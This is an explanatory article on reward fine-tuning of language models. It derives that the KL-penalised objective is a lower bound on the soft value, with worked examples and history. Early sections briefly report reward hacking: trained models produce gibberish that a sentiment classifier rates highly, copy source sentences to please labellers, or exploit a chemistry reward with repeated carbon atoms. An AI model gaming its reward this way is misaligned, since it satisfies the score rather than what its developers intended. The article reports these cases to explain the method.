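# The KL penalty in reward fine-tuning as a lower bound on soft value

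## Fine-tuning a model against a reward, and the penalty for leaving the starting model

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next piece in a very large body of text, and usually go on to train it on examples of good answers. Many then add reward fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour moves away from where it was before this stage, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Most people who use the penalty think of it as a precaution. The score minus the penalty is also a lower bound on the soft value, which summarises how well the starting model's possible answers score, with extra weight on the best of them.

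### How a model assigns a probability to a whole answer

A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in OpenAI's GPT-2). Software draws the next token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. For example, a three-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. For long answers the product is tiny (about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹ for two hundred tokens at 0.5 each), so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum (here about −139, using natural logarithms).

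A language model assigns a probability to every answer it could give to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains by reward, such a rule of behaviour is called a policy. The probability that the policy π produces y in reply to the prompt x is written π(y | x). Here y is a complete output, or trajectory. In a chat, this is the whole answer. If the model runs programs or searches the web, the trajectory includes all the model's tokens and the results that came back. As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual set-up for language models is simpler than most reinforcement learning, because the prompt comes from a dataset and the complete answer counts as a single action that receives one score.

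### Where the reward comes from

In each round of training, software samples answers to a batch of prompts from the current policy, computes a reward r(x, y) for each, and adjusts the network's parameters to make answers with better-than-usual rewards more probable and the others less probable. The next round samples from the adjusted policy. Unlike training by imitation, this method doesn't need correct answers written in advance, only a person or program to score the answers the policy produces.

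For qualities such as helpfulness or style, the scorer is usually a reward model, a second network that developers train on human comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people a passage with four continuations and asked them to pick the best. They then trained a network r to maximize, on average, exp(r) for the chosen continuation divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four. Adding the same constant to all four scores doesn't change this ratio, so they normalized the rewards to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the starting model's answers.

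This can work with surprisingly little data. With 5,000 comparisons, people preferred the fine-tuned model's continuations to the starting model's 86% of the time. But a reward model only approximates what people want, and its training data are noisy. When two of the researchers each picked the best of four options, they agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. In the same team's experiments on summarisation, the fine-tuned models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and the labellers preferred the results even to summaries written by humans. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it is a quick way to check for accuracy. If so, the models learned to produce what the labellers preferred, which differed from what the researchers meant by a good summary.

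A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check instead, such as whether the final number in a mathematical solution is correct or whether a program passes its tests. It typically takes only two values. In *SAGE* (2026), a method for training on such problems, each trajectory receives 1 or 0. The training loop stays the same. This avoids the errors of a learned reward network, but an automatic rule can still have gaps. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write chemical formulas, with a reward that software computed from properties useful in drugs. The network could exploit the reward with a string of carbon atoms, "CCCCC...", which scores unrealistically high on one of those properties, and they had to patch the rule.

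### What maximising the reward alone would do

Suppose training maximised only the average reward. That average weights each answer's reward by its probability under π, so moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one always raises it. If one answer scores 1.00 and the next best 0.99, the best policy gives the first answer every time. If several answers tie for the top score, any division of the probability among them is equally good, including giving all of it to one. Ties are normal with verifiable rewards, where every correct solution scores 1.

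Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and stress that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would lead to it. They concede that there is a case for saying a translator or a summariser needs only its single best output, but answer that a full distribution also gives a measure of the model's uncertainty, and that methods which use the whole distribution often beat the single most likely output. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to the average-reward objective itself, with the KL penalty only opposing it.

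A training run of limited length may not reach the optimum described above, but it can go badly wrong well before that point. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model without any penalty to write text that a sentiment classifier would call positive. Whatever the opening passage, the model continued with strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. They also tried an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the policy's output varied, and still got gibberish. Variety alone does not keep text readable, because there are far more ways to write nonsense than sense. The training objective also needed some reference to the starting model, which could already write.

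### Measuring the distance from the starting model

Write π0 for the reference policy, usually the model as it was before reward training. The KL divergence of π from π0 is the average, over answers drawn from π, of the log-ratio of the two probabilities:

KL(π || π0) = average under π of log( π(y | x) / π0(y | x) )

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise.

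Take a prompt with just two possible answers, A and B, where π0 gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. Suppose training moves the policy to 0.5 for each. Then

KL(π || π0) = 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1) = −0.294 + 0.805 = 0.511 nats.

Swapping the two policies gives a different number:

KL(π0 || π) = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

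The two directions differ drastically at the extremes. A policy that always answers A has dropped B completely, yet KL(π || π0) is only log(1/0.9), or 0.105 nats. KL(π0 || π) is infinite, because π0 sometimes gives an answer that π never gives. Conversely, if π gave some third answer that π0 could never produce, KL(π || π0) would be infinite. So the direction used in reward training penalizes a policy heavily for writing what the starting model would hardly ever write, but only lightly for no longer writing some of what it would. *ARMOR* (2026) found in experiments that valid lines of reasoning were lost under the standard penalty, and attributes the loss to this asymmetry.

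Textbooks often call KL(π || π0) "mode-seeking" (minimizing it concentrates the policy on a few likely answers) and KL(π0 || π) "mass-covering" (minimizing it spreads the policy over all of them). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) warn in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that these labels do not carry over neatly to training with a reward. They find that how varied the model's answers remain depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how differences in reward compare with differences in probability under the reference policy.

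This direction of the KL is also easy to estimate. KL(π || π0) is an average over answers from the policy in training, which the training loop already generates. The only extra step is to compute each answer's probability under the reference policy.

### The objective and its usual reading

The standard objective of reward fine-tuning puts the two parts together:

J(π) = average reward under π − β × KL(π || π0)

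The coefficient β is positive and is usually read as the minimum reward that each nat of divergence must add to be worthwhile. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model and leaves it less room to increase reward.

Suppose that in the two-answer example A earns a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1, and that β is 0.5.

| Probability of B under π | Average reward | KL divergence from π0 (nats) | Objective J |
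|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (no training) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.245 |
| 1 (collapse) | 1 | 2.303 | −0.151 |

A collapsed policy now scores worse than the starting model, and a policy between the two scores best. This penalty succeeds where the entropy bonus failed because minus the KL divergence equals the entropy of π plus the average under π of log π0, an identity that *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states as a lemma. The penalty therefore includes both an entropy bonus and a bonus for text that is probable under the starting model, and gibberish gets very little of the second.

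The same paper proves that if π0 gives every answer some probability, the best policy under the penalty does too, and it concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. This is true only in the sense that no answer's probability falls to exactly zero. With β at 0.05 in the example, the best policy gives A a probability of about two in a hundred million. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the objective itself tends to favour a policy with little diversity when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn equal rewards, as is common in real training.

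### Where the practice came from

The penalty was used before large language models in KL control, a branch of control theory in which a controller maximises its reward while staying close to a prior policy. Jaques and colleagues applied it to networks that generate sequences. They trained a network on melodies from 30,000 songs, kept a frozen copy as the prior policy, and trained another copy with a reward for following rules of music theory, minus a penalty for diverging from the frozen copy. This training reduced the share of notes in excessively repeated runs from 63% to almost none. For comparison, they trained a network on the rules alone. Its notes looked essentially random under the frozen copy's probabilities, so it had lost what it had learned from the songs.

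Ziegler and colleagues adopted the penalty for GPT-2 and combined it with a reward model fitted to human choices, which became the pattern for later work. They gave three reasons for the penalty: it acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy within the range of text where the reward model is reliable, and it was part of how they defined their style tasks. Labellers in those tasks judged only style, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and relevant. Lambert reports that most training on human preferences still uses such a penalty in 2026, but notes in *Lecture 10* that many recipes with verifiable rewards have dropped it.

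These are good reasons to penalize leaving the starting model, but they don't favor the KL penalty over other penalties. Two facts about logarithms give a more specific reason to use it.

### A smooth maximum and an inequality

The log-sum-exp of a list of numbers is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. For 1, 2 and 5 it is log(e¹ + e² + e⁵) ≈ 5.07, just above the largest number, because e⁵ is much larger than e¹ and e². Mathematicians therefore treat it as a smooth version of the maximum. It already appears in the work of Jaques and colleagues. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a position depends on the maximum over possible next actions, and with the KL penalty a log-sum-exp replaces that maximum.

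The soft value is a weighted log-sum-exp. It replaces the plain sum with an average under the reference policy and uses β to set the scale:

V = β × log( average under π0 of exp(r/β) )

Because the weights add up to one, V lies between the average reward under π0 and the highest reward that π0 can reach. In the two-answer example, the average is 0.1 and the maximum is 1. The soft value is 0.109 with β = 5, close to the average. It rises to 0.247 with β = 0.5 and to 0.885 with β = 0.05, most of the way to the maximum. No policy can score higher than 0.247 at β = 0.5, and the even-handed policy in the table scored just below that, at 0.245.

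The other fact is Jensen's inequality, which for the logarithm means that the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs. For example, if a quantity is 1 or 9 with equal chance, its average is 5, and log 5 = 1.609, while the average of its logs is (log 1 + log 9)/2 = 1.099. The inequality holds because the logarithm's curve bends downwards, so a straight line between two points on the curve runs below it. The two sides are equal only when the quantity does not vary.

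The soft value is the log of an average, so by Jensen's inequality it is at least as large as the corresponding average of logs. The objective J is an average that contains logs. Connecting the two will also explain something the practical reasons do not: why the penalty is a KL divergence, why it is measured from the starting model, and why it is taken in this direction.

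## Deriving the bound and its exact gap

The bound holds for each prompt separately, so we fix one prompt x and write π(y) for π(y | x). Averaging both sides over a dataset of prompts gives the bound for the dataset.

### From the soft value to the objective

First write the average inside the soft value as a sum over every answer the reference policy could give:

V = β log Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The weights in this sum are probabilities under π0, but training draws its answers from π. Multiplying and dividing each term by π(y) turns the sum into an average under π without changing its value:

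V = β log Σ π(y) × [π0(y)/π(y)] × exp(r(y)/β)

By Jensen's inequality, the log of this average is at least as large as the average of the logs:

V ≥ β Σ π(y) × log( [π0(y)/π(y)] × exp(r(y)/β) )

The log of a product is a sum of logs, and the log of exp(r(y)/β) is just r(y)/β, so the β in front cancels the β underneath:

V ≥ Σ π(y) r(y) + β Σ π(y) log( π0(y)/π(y) )

The first sum is the average reward under π. The second is the KL divergence with its ratio inverted, so it equals −KL(π || π0). The right-hand side is therefore J(π), and V ≥ J(π) for every policy π.

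The KL divergence enters at the second line, with the ratio π0(y)/π(y). This ratio is an importance weight, which corrects for sampling from one distribution while averaging over another. If π gives an answer five times as often as π0 does, each occurrence should count for a fifth as much. Jensen's inequality then moves the logarithm inside the average, where the log of the weight becomes a separate term. The penalty refers to the starting model because V is an average over that model's answers, and it uses a log-ratio because V is a logarithm. The answers are sampled from π, so the log-ratio is averaged under π, which sets the direction of the divergence.

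Korbak and colleagues give the same steps in an appendix, with β set to 1 and rewards that are never positive, so that exp(r) is a probability. The algebra holds without either restriction.

### When the bound holds

The coefficient β must be positive. Multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it, so with a negative β the objective would lie above V.

The policy π must also give only answers that π0 can give. Otherwise the KL divergence is infinite and J(π) is minus infinity, so the inequality holds trivially. This condition is normally met because a language model's output layer gives every token some probability. It can fail if the reference policy includes a rule that sets some tokens' probabilities to zero.

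If π never gives some answer that π0 could, the second line of the derivation would divide by zero, so we leave that answer out of the sum. Its term is positive, so removing it makes the sum smaller, and V is still at least as large as J(π).

Finally, the average of exp(r/β) under π0 must be finite. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, guarantees this by assuming a finite vocabulary, answers of limited length and a bounded reward, which fit most real training. With infinitely many possible answers, the average can be infinite even though every reward is finite, and then the bound places no limit on the objective. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026), an economics paper that uses the same mathematics to study access to job offers, adds a condition for a best policy to exist, which in the notation used here is that the average of |r/β| × exp(r/β) must also be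 finite. Without it, the policy that ought to be best has both an infinite average reward and an infinite divergence, so its objective is undefined, although other policies come arbitrarily close to V.

### The exact size of the gap

An inequality doesn't say how much J(π) falls short. A different route gives the shortfall exactly. Define the target policy π* by multiplying each answer's probability under π0 by exp(r/β) and rescaling so that the results add up to one:

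π*(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / exp(V/β)

The denominator is correct because exp(V/β) is, by the definition of V, the sum of all the numerators. Taking logs and rearranging gives the reward of any answer in terms of the two policies:

r(y) = V + β log( π*(y)/π0(y) )

Now substitute this for the reward in the objective:

J(π) = average under π of [ V + β log( π*(y)/π0(y) ) − β log( π(y)/π0(y) ) ]

The two π0 terms cancel, and what remains is

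J(π) = V − β × average under π of log( π(y)/π*(y) ) = V − β KL(π || π*)

Every step here is an equality, so the derivation doesn't need Jensen's inequality. Zhang states the result as a lemma that holds for every π, and Richemond and Maginnis prove it by much the same substitution in *A Short Variational Proof of Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q* (2017). *Information from coincidences* (2026) calls the leftover divergence a "misspecification penalty", a good name for the loss from using π when π* was the right choice.

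The bound follows because a KL divergence is never negative. For any positive number z, log z is at most z − 1, with equality only at z = 1. If z = π*(y)/π(y), the average of z under π is at most 1, so the average of log z is at most 0. KL(π || π*) is minus that average, so it is at least 0, and it equals 0 only when the two policies agree everywhere. So π* reaches V, and every other policy scores strictly less.

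In *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, Tan and Hong (2025) use Lagrange multipliers to find the same optimum. They stress that its form comes from the objective and does not depend on the training algorithm.

The target also makes sense for outright bans. If every acceptable answer has a reward of 0 and every unacceptable one has a reward of minus infinity, then exp(r/β) is 1 or 0, and V is β times the log of the probability that the starting model gives an acceptable answer. In Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never curse, the target policy is the starting model with the cursing answers removed and all other probabilities scaled up by the same factor. *Information on trajectories* (2026) confirms that the general formula covers this case, in which a policy that gives any probability to a banned outcome scores minus infinity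 and is never optimal.

### What training does to the gap

KL(π || π0), the penalty in the objective, grows from zero as training moves the model away from π0. A second divergence, KL(π || π*), measures how far π still is from π*, and it shrinks towards zero if training succeeds. The soft value depends only on π0, the reward and β, so it stays fixed while π changes. If J rises by 0.1, the gap between J and the soft value therefore shrinks by exactly 0.1.

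The bound is tight, meaning its two sides are equal, when π = π*. Developers can watch J rise during training, but they usually don't know V, so they can't calculate the remaining gap from J. If J plateaus, the policy may have nearly reached π*, or the optimiser may be stuck far from it. Korbak and colleagues write that J is proportional to −KL(π || π*), which ranks policies correctly but leaves out the constant V needed to tell these two cases apart.

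Putting π = π0 into the identity gives the gap before training starts:

V = average reward under π0 + β KL(π0 || π*)

Zhang derives this equation as well. The second term is the most that training can add to the objective.

A real network can represent only some policies, and π* may not be among them. If it isn't, the best that training can achieve is V minus β times the smallest KL(π || π*) among those it can represent. Further optimisation cannot remove this remaining gap.

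This also affects the choice of training method. Zhang compares maximising J with a regression that fits the logarithm of π* directly, by minimising the average squared log-ratio of π to π*. Both methods have the same solution if the network can represent π*, but otherwise they may settle on different policies, because they measure the distance from π* differently.

### Three answers, worked in full

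In this example, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and β = 1. The starting model rarely gives the best answer.

| Answer | Probability under π0 | Reward | π0 × exp(r) | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.400 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 0.680 | 0.389 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 0.369 | 0.211 |

The fourth column adds up to 1.749, so V = log 1.749 = 0.559. Dividing the column by 1.749 gives the target π*. A is still more likely than C under π*, even though C's reward is higher by 2. That difference multiplies the odds of C against A by e², or about 7.4, but the odds started at 1 to 14.

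Here is the objective for four policies:

| Policy | Average reward | KL from π0 | Objective J | Gap V − J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 (no training) | 0.350 | 0 | 0.350 | 0.209 |
| Always A | 0 | 0.357 | −0.357 | 0.916 |
| Always C | 2 | 2.996 | −0.996 | 1.555 |
| π* | 0.811 | 0.252 | 0.559 | 0 |

According to the identity, each gap should equal KL(π || π*), since β is 1. For the untrained policy,

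KL(π0 || π*) = 0.70 × log(0.70/0.400) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.389) + 0.05 × log(0.05/0.211) = 0.391 − 0.110 − 0.072 = 0.209

For the policy that always gives C, the divergence is log(1/0.2112) = 1.555, which again matches the gap. This policy earns the highest possible reward but has the worst objective in the table, because its penalty of almost 3 nats is larger than the reward.

Jensen's inequality also holds with equality for "always C", because the policy gives only one answer, so the quantity inside the average doesn't vary. The whole gap, log(1.7490/0.3695) = 1.555, comes from the answers A and B, which drop out of the sum because π gives them no probability.

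Suppose the network in the example cannot distinguish B from C, so training can change how often it gives A but must leave B five times as common as C. The best policy under this restriction gives A, B and C probabilities of about 0.421, 0.483 and 0.097. Its objective is 0.509, so a gap of 0.050 remains however long training runs. Fitting the squared log-ratio over answers drawn from π0, as in the regression Zhang describes, would give B and C a combined probability of 0.591 instead of 0.579.

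Tan and Hong show that with a verifiable reward, if training follows an idealised path, the gap depends only on the current accuracy and the target's accuracy. Along that path, training changes the total probability of correct answers but not their probabilities relative to one another. The smallest case is the earlier two-answer example with β = 0.5, where the target gives the correct answer with probability 0.451. For a policy that gives it half the time, KL(π || π*) is only 0.005 nats, which is why its objective of 0.245 is just below the soft value of 0.247.

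### From the average reward to the maximum

Repeating the three-answer calculation for other values of β gives the following:

| β | V | π* for A, B, C | Gap at π0 | Gap at "always C" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.394 | 0.634, 0.291, 0.075 | 0.044 | 10.377 |
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 | 0.209 | 1.555 |
| 0.25 | 1.274 | 0.004, 0.084, 0.912 | 0.924 | 0.023 |

When β is large, r/β is small and exp(r/β) is nearly a straight line in r, so the log of its average is close to the average of r/β. V therefore approaches the average reward under π0, here 0.35. Keeping one more term of the expansion gives a useful approximation:

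V ≈ average reward + (variance of the reward) / (2β)

The reward variance under π0 is 0.3275, so at β = 4 the formula gives 0.391, while the exact value is 0.394. When β is large, there is little to gain from training, and that gain depends on how much the starting model's answers differ in reward.

When β is small, the answer with the highest reward dominates the sum. Keeping only its term gives

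V ≈ maximum reward − β log(1/π0(best answer))

At β = 0.25 this is 2 − 0.25 × 2.996 = 1.251, close to the exact 1.274. The right-hand side is also the objective of the policy that always gives the best answer, so by the bound, V is at least this large. V also cannot exceed the maximum reward, so it approaches that maximum as β goes to zero, provided π0 gives the best answer nonzero probability. Richemond and Maginnis identify this limit with ordinary Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that uses a plain maximum.

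The rarer the best answer is, the smaller β must be to bring V close to the maximum. In this example, β = 0.033 is enough to guarantee that V is within 0.1 of the maximum. If the starting model gave the best answer once in a million attempts, the same formula would give a β of about 0.007.

Between the limits, V never falls as β decreases. For any fixed policy, lowering β never increases the penalty, so J never falls. V is the largest value of J over all policies, so it never falls either.

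Some papers omit the β in front of the logarithm, which matters when comparing their formulas. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, define the soft value without it, which gives the same quantity in units of β. Richemond and Maginnis leave it out of their proposition but include it in their formula for the value a few lines later. In the three-answer example with β = 4, the logarithm alone is 0.098. The untrained policy already scores 0.35, so the logarithm without β can't be an upper bound on J.

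### With a uniform reference, the penalty becomes an entropy bonus

Suppose there are N possible answers and π0 gives each of them probability 1/N. Then log(π0(y)/π(y)) is −log π(y) − log N. Its average under π is the entropy of π minus log N, so the objective becomes

J(π) = average reward under π + β × entropy of π − β log N

The last term is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on training. That leaves the entropy bonus of ordinary reinforcement learning, and the soft value becomes a plain log-sum-exp of the rewards, apart from the same constant. The derivation is the same except for the reference policy.

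In the three-answer example, a uniform reference would raise the target probability of C from 0.211 to 0.665, because C would no longer start at a disadvantage. For text, a uniform reference fails badly because it gives the same probability to each of the roughly e²¹⁶⁵ strings of two hundred GPT-2 tokens. This is consistent with the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got from an entropy bonus.

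The two versions are closely related, however. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, uses a uniform distribution over actions and points out that this loses no generality, because the reward can absorb any other choice. Replacing r(y) with r(y) + β log π0(y) absorbs π0. In the example, the adjusted rewards of A, B and C are −0.357, −0.386 and −0.996. Each is also the objective of the policy that always gives that answer. The plain log-sum-exp of the adjusted rewards is 0.559, the same soft value as before.

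### Where the formula comes from

Physicists found this mathematics long before language models existed. The free energy of a physical system is F = E − TS, where E is its average energy, T its temperature and S its entropy. If we replace energy with minus the reward and temperature with β, minimising free energy becomes maximising reward plus an entropy bonus. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) traces the general principle to a theorem in chapter 11 of *Elementary Principles of Statistical Mechanics* (1902), in which Gibbs derived the laws of heat from the statistics of large collections of systems.

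The version with a KL divergence usually carries the names of Donsker and Varadhan (1975), in *Asymptotic evaluation of certain Markov process expectations for large time. I. II*. In present notation it reads

log( average under π0 of exp(g) ) = maximum over π of [ average of g under π − KL(π || π0) ]

Setting g = r/β and multiplying by β gives the soft value on the left and the best objective on the right. *Partitioning a macroscopic system into independent subsystems* (2017) derives the formula from Jensen's inequality, as above, and calls it a generalisation of Gibbs's relation for the free energy.

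The same inequality is useful with the roles reversed. Fix the policy and let g vary, and it becomes a formula for the divergence:

KL(π || π0) = maximum over g of [ average of g under π − log( average under π0 of exp(g) ) ]

Any reward function then gives a lower bound on how far a policy has moved. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the bound on the divergence for "always C" is 2 − 0.559 = 1.441 nats, and the true value is 2.996 nats. The names of the two formulas vary across fields. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* credits this second formula to Donsker and Varadhan and the first to Gibbs, while many other works name the first after Donsker and Varadhan.

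Control theorists came to the soft value from a different problem: how to steer a system that random noise keeps pushing off course. Kappen (2005), in *A linear theory for control of non-linear stochastic systems*, studies a controller that pays a cost for where the system goes and a further cost that grows with the square of its own effort. He assumes that effort is cheap in directions where the noise is strong and expensive where it is weak. The effort cost is then a constant λ times the KL divergence between the controlled and uncontrolled trajectories. The lowest achievable cost has a familiar form:

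lowest cost = −λ log( average over uncontrolled trajectories of exp(−cost/λ) )

If the cost is minus the reward and λ is β, this is minus the soft value. *The response field approach to path integral control* (2026) notes that the result also follows more directly from the KL formulation. Kappen credits the logarithmic change of variables to Schrödinger, and its first use in control to Fleming in 1978.

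The formula made hard control problems easier because an average over simulated trajectories could replace a nonlinear equation. But the average can be difficult to estimate. In Kappen's test, a particle had to pass through one of two openings in a barrier, and most uncontrolled trajectories hit the barrier. Even with 100,000 uncontrolled trajectories, some estimates of the cost were off by about 6. When he concentrated the sampling around good routes, the largest error was about 0.1 with 100 trajectories.

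Todorov reached a similar result in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* for systems that move in steps between a finite number of states. Without control, the system moves from state i to state j with probability p(i, j). The controller may choose any other probabilities that keep impossible moves impossible, but their KL divergence from the originals is added to the cost. If v(j) is the lowest expected cost from state j onwards, the best new probabilities are proportional to p(i, j) × exp(−v(j)). This is the target policy for a single step, with −v in place of the reward. Substituting z = exp(−v) makes the equation for the lowest expected costs linear, and repeated matrix multiplication can solve it. Todorov later called the original probabilities the "passive dynamics", which correspond to the starting model in reward fine-tuning.

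Todorov also used the small-β limit to find shortest paths on a grid. He took a random walk as the uncontrolled behaviour and gave each step a fixed penalty. When the step penalty is large, the KL penalty hardly matters, and the total penalty divided by the step penalty approaches the length of the shortest path. A step penalty of 50 gave every length correctly after rounding down. He warned against setting it much higher, because the exponentials would become too small for the computer to tell from zero. Code that computes V with a small β can have the opposite problem, because exp(r/β) grows too large to store. The usual fix is to subtract the largest reward before taking exponentials and add it back at the end.

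In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) rewrote Todorov's problems as the minimisation of a KL divergence and showed that Kappen's earlier method was a special case. In 2018 Levine listed several research programmes that shared the same framework and objective, though each had its own name and derivation.

Richemond and Maginnis applied the formula to policies to explain why two kinds of reinforcement learning are closely related. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, whereas Q-learning estimates how good each action is and derives a policy from the estimates. Other researchers had just proved that the two become equivalent when policy-gradient methods add an entropy bonus and Q-learning uses a smooth maximum. For a single decision, this follows almost immediately from the formula, because the best value of the regularised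 objective is the log-sum-exp, which is a smooth maximum. The standard set-up treats a language model's complete answer as a single decision, so their simplest case is the relevant one here.

Zhang notes that the same closed-form solution underlies several older training algorithms, including relative entropy policy search from 2010. His method replaces π0 with the sampler, the copy of the model that generated the data. The identity still holds because it doesn't depend on where the reference policy came from.

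It is also possible to use π* without training the language model. Hwang and colleagues work with language-model agents that they can access only through a company's interface, so they cannot change the parameters. They run several trajectories in parallel and train a small separate network to predict future reward, which roughly approximates the soft value. At intervals they drop unpromising trajectories and duplicate promising ones, so that the remaining trajectories approximate a sample from π*. On tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments, this beat methods that only change the prompt. With enough computation, it also beat reinforcement learning on models whose parameters could be trained.

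## Judging what the derivation justifies

The derivation explains the KL penalty only if there is already a reason to care about the soft value. The penalty comes from bounding that quantity, and it would not arise from the average reward under π, which contains neither a logarithm nor a reference policy.

The inequality V ≥ J(π) gives no reason to prefer the KL penalty. V is the maximum of J, and any objective is at most its own maximum, whatever the penalty. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) studies a family of divergences that could replace the KL. One member is half the average under π0 of (π(y)/π0(y) − 1)². In the three-answer example with β = 1, the maximum of the objective under this penalty is 0.514, compared with 0.559 under the KL penalty. This maximum equals the average reward plus the variance of the reward divided by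 2β, the same expression that approximates V when β is large. The objective with this penalty is also a lower bound on its own maximum, so training could just as well use that objective. To prefer the KL penalty, one needs a reason to want the log of an average of exponentials in particular.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues find that reason in Bayesian inference, the updating of a probability distribution in the light of evidence. They treat π0 as the prior, the distribution before any evidence about quality arrives. They then introduce an optimality variable O, which is either 1 or 0, and set the probability that O = 1 for an answer y to exp(r(y)). Bayes' rule gives the distribution of answers once we learn that O = 1:

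p(y | O = 1) = π0(y) exp(r(y)) / p(O = 1)

This is the target policy π* with β = 1. The denominator is the probability that a random answer from the starting model has O = 1, and its logarithm is the soft value. Statisticians call this logarithm the log evidence and J an evidence lower bound. Variational inference usually maximises such a bound to approximate a distribution that is hard to sample from, using the closest member of a family that is easier to work with.

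Their example is a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose that the starting model has three possible replies:

| Reply | Probability under π0 | Probability of being inoffensive | Probability given that the reply is inoffensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.517 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.466 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.017 |

A random reply is inoffensive with probability 0.58, so the soft value is log 0.58 = −0.545. The untrained model's objective is the average log-probability that its replies are inoffensive, −0.678. Training can close the gap of 0.133 by moving the model towards the last column.

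On this reading, the starting model and the reward together define what the developers want. Korbak and colleagues see a practical benefit in separating the choice of target from the method of reaching it. A model can perform badly because the target was wrong or because training didn't get close to it, and these failures need different remedies. Developers can also reach the target without training. If a reply is either acceptable or not, they can sample from the starting model until they get an acceptable one.

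### Is it the divergence that does the work?

The same paper also argues that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward without a divergence term produces degenerate text, while minimising a divergence without reinforcement learning works well. Korbak and colleagues call this a double dissociation and conclude that divergence minimisation accounts for the method's success. One can still write the objective as an average reward, but only by adding β log(π0(y)/π(y)) to the reward. That term depends on the policy, and reinforcement learning gives no reason to include it.

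The second half of the argument relies on generative distributional control, a method that first defines a target distribution and then trains the model to match it. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues describe it in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*. The target is π0 multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of features, such as whether a text mentions a woman. The method adjusts the weights until the target has the requested feature averages, then minimises KL(π* || π), which averages the log-ratio under the target π* instead of under the model π. A developer can ask for half of all texts to mention a woman, which a reward computed for one text at a time cannot express.

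More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) shows that supervised training on the starting model's answers, with each answer weighted by exp(r/β), also minimises KL(π* || π). In experiments on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, this method performed about as well as standard baselines.

Fine-tuning therefore doesn't require reinforcement learning algorithms. The reward still contributes, because in each of these methods the reward or the requested features shape the target, and matching π0 alone would leave the model unchanged. In KL-regularised training, raising J is the same thing as reducing the divergence from π*, so no experiment could show that one explains the result rather than the other.

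The claim that training without the penalty degenerates has also held less generally since 2022. Lambert notes that many recipes omit the penalty, which would make little sense if dropping it reliably ruined the model. A defender of the Bayesian view could answer that these runs may stay fairly close to π0 anyway, because they start there and take small steps. That would support staying close to π0 in general, but not this particular penalty. Matching π* also preserves diversity only where π* has some, and π* can lack it.

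### How literal is the likelihood?

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the likelihood comes from a model of how the evidence arose. Here it comes from a decision to exponentiate the reward. Korbak and colleagues call this the standard approach and say there are others. Fan more accurately calls exp(r/β) a "pseudo-likelihood" and the result a generalised Bayes posterior.

If the rewards have an upper limit, subtracting that limit from all of them meets the requirement that rewards are never positive, and it leaves π* unchanged. Larger shifts are also allowed, so the probability that an answer is "optimal" is arbitrary, and only the ratios between answers matter. In the three-answer example, subtracting 2 from the rewards makes p(O = 1) equal to 0.237 and subtracting 5 makes it 0.012, but both shifts give the same target policy.

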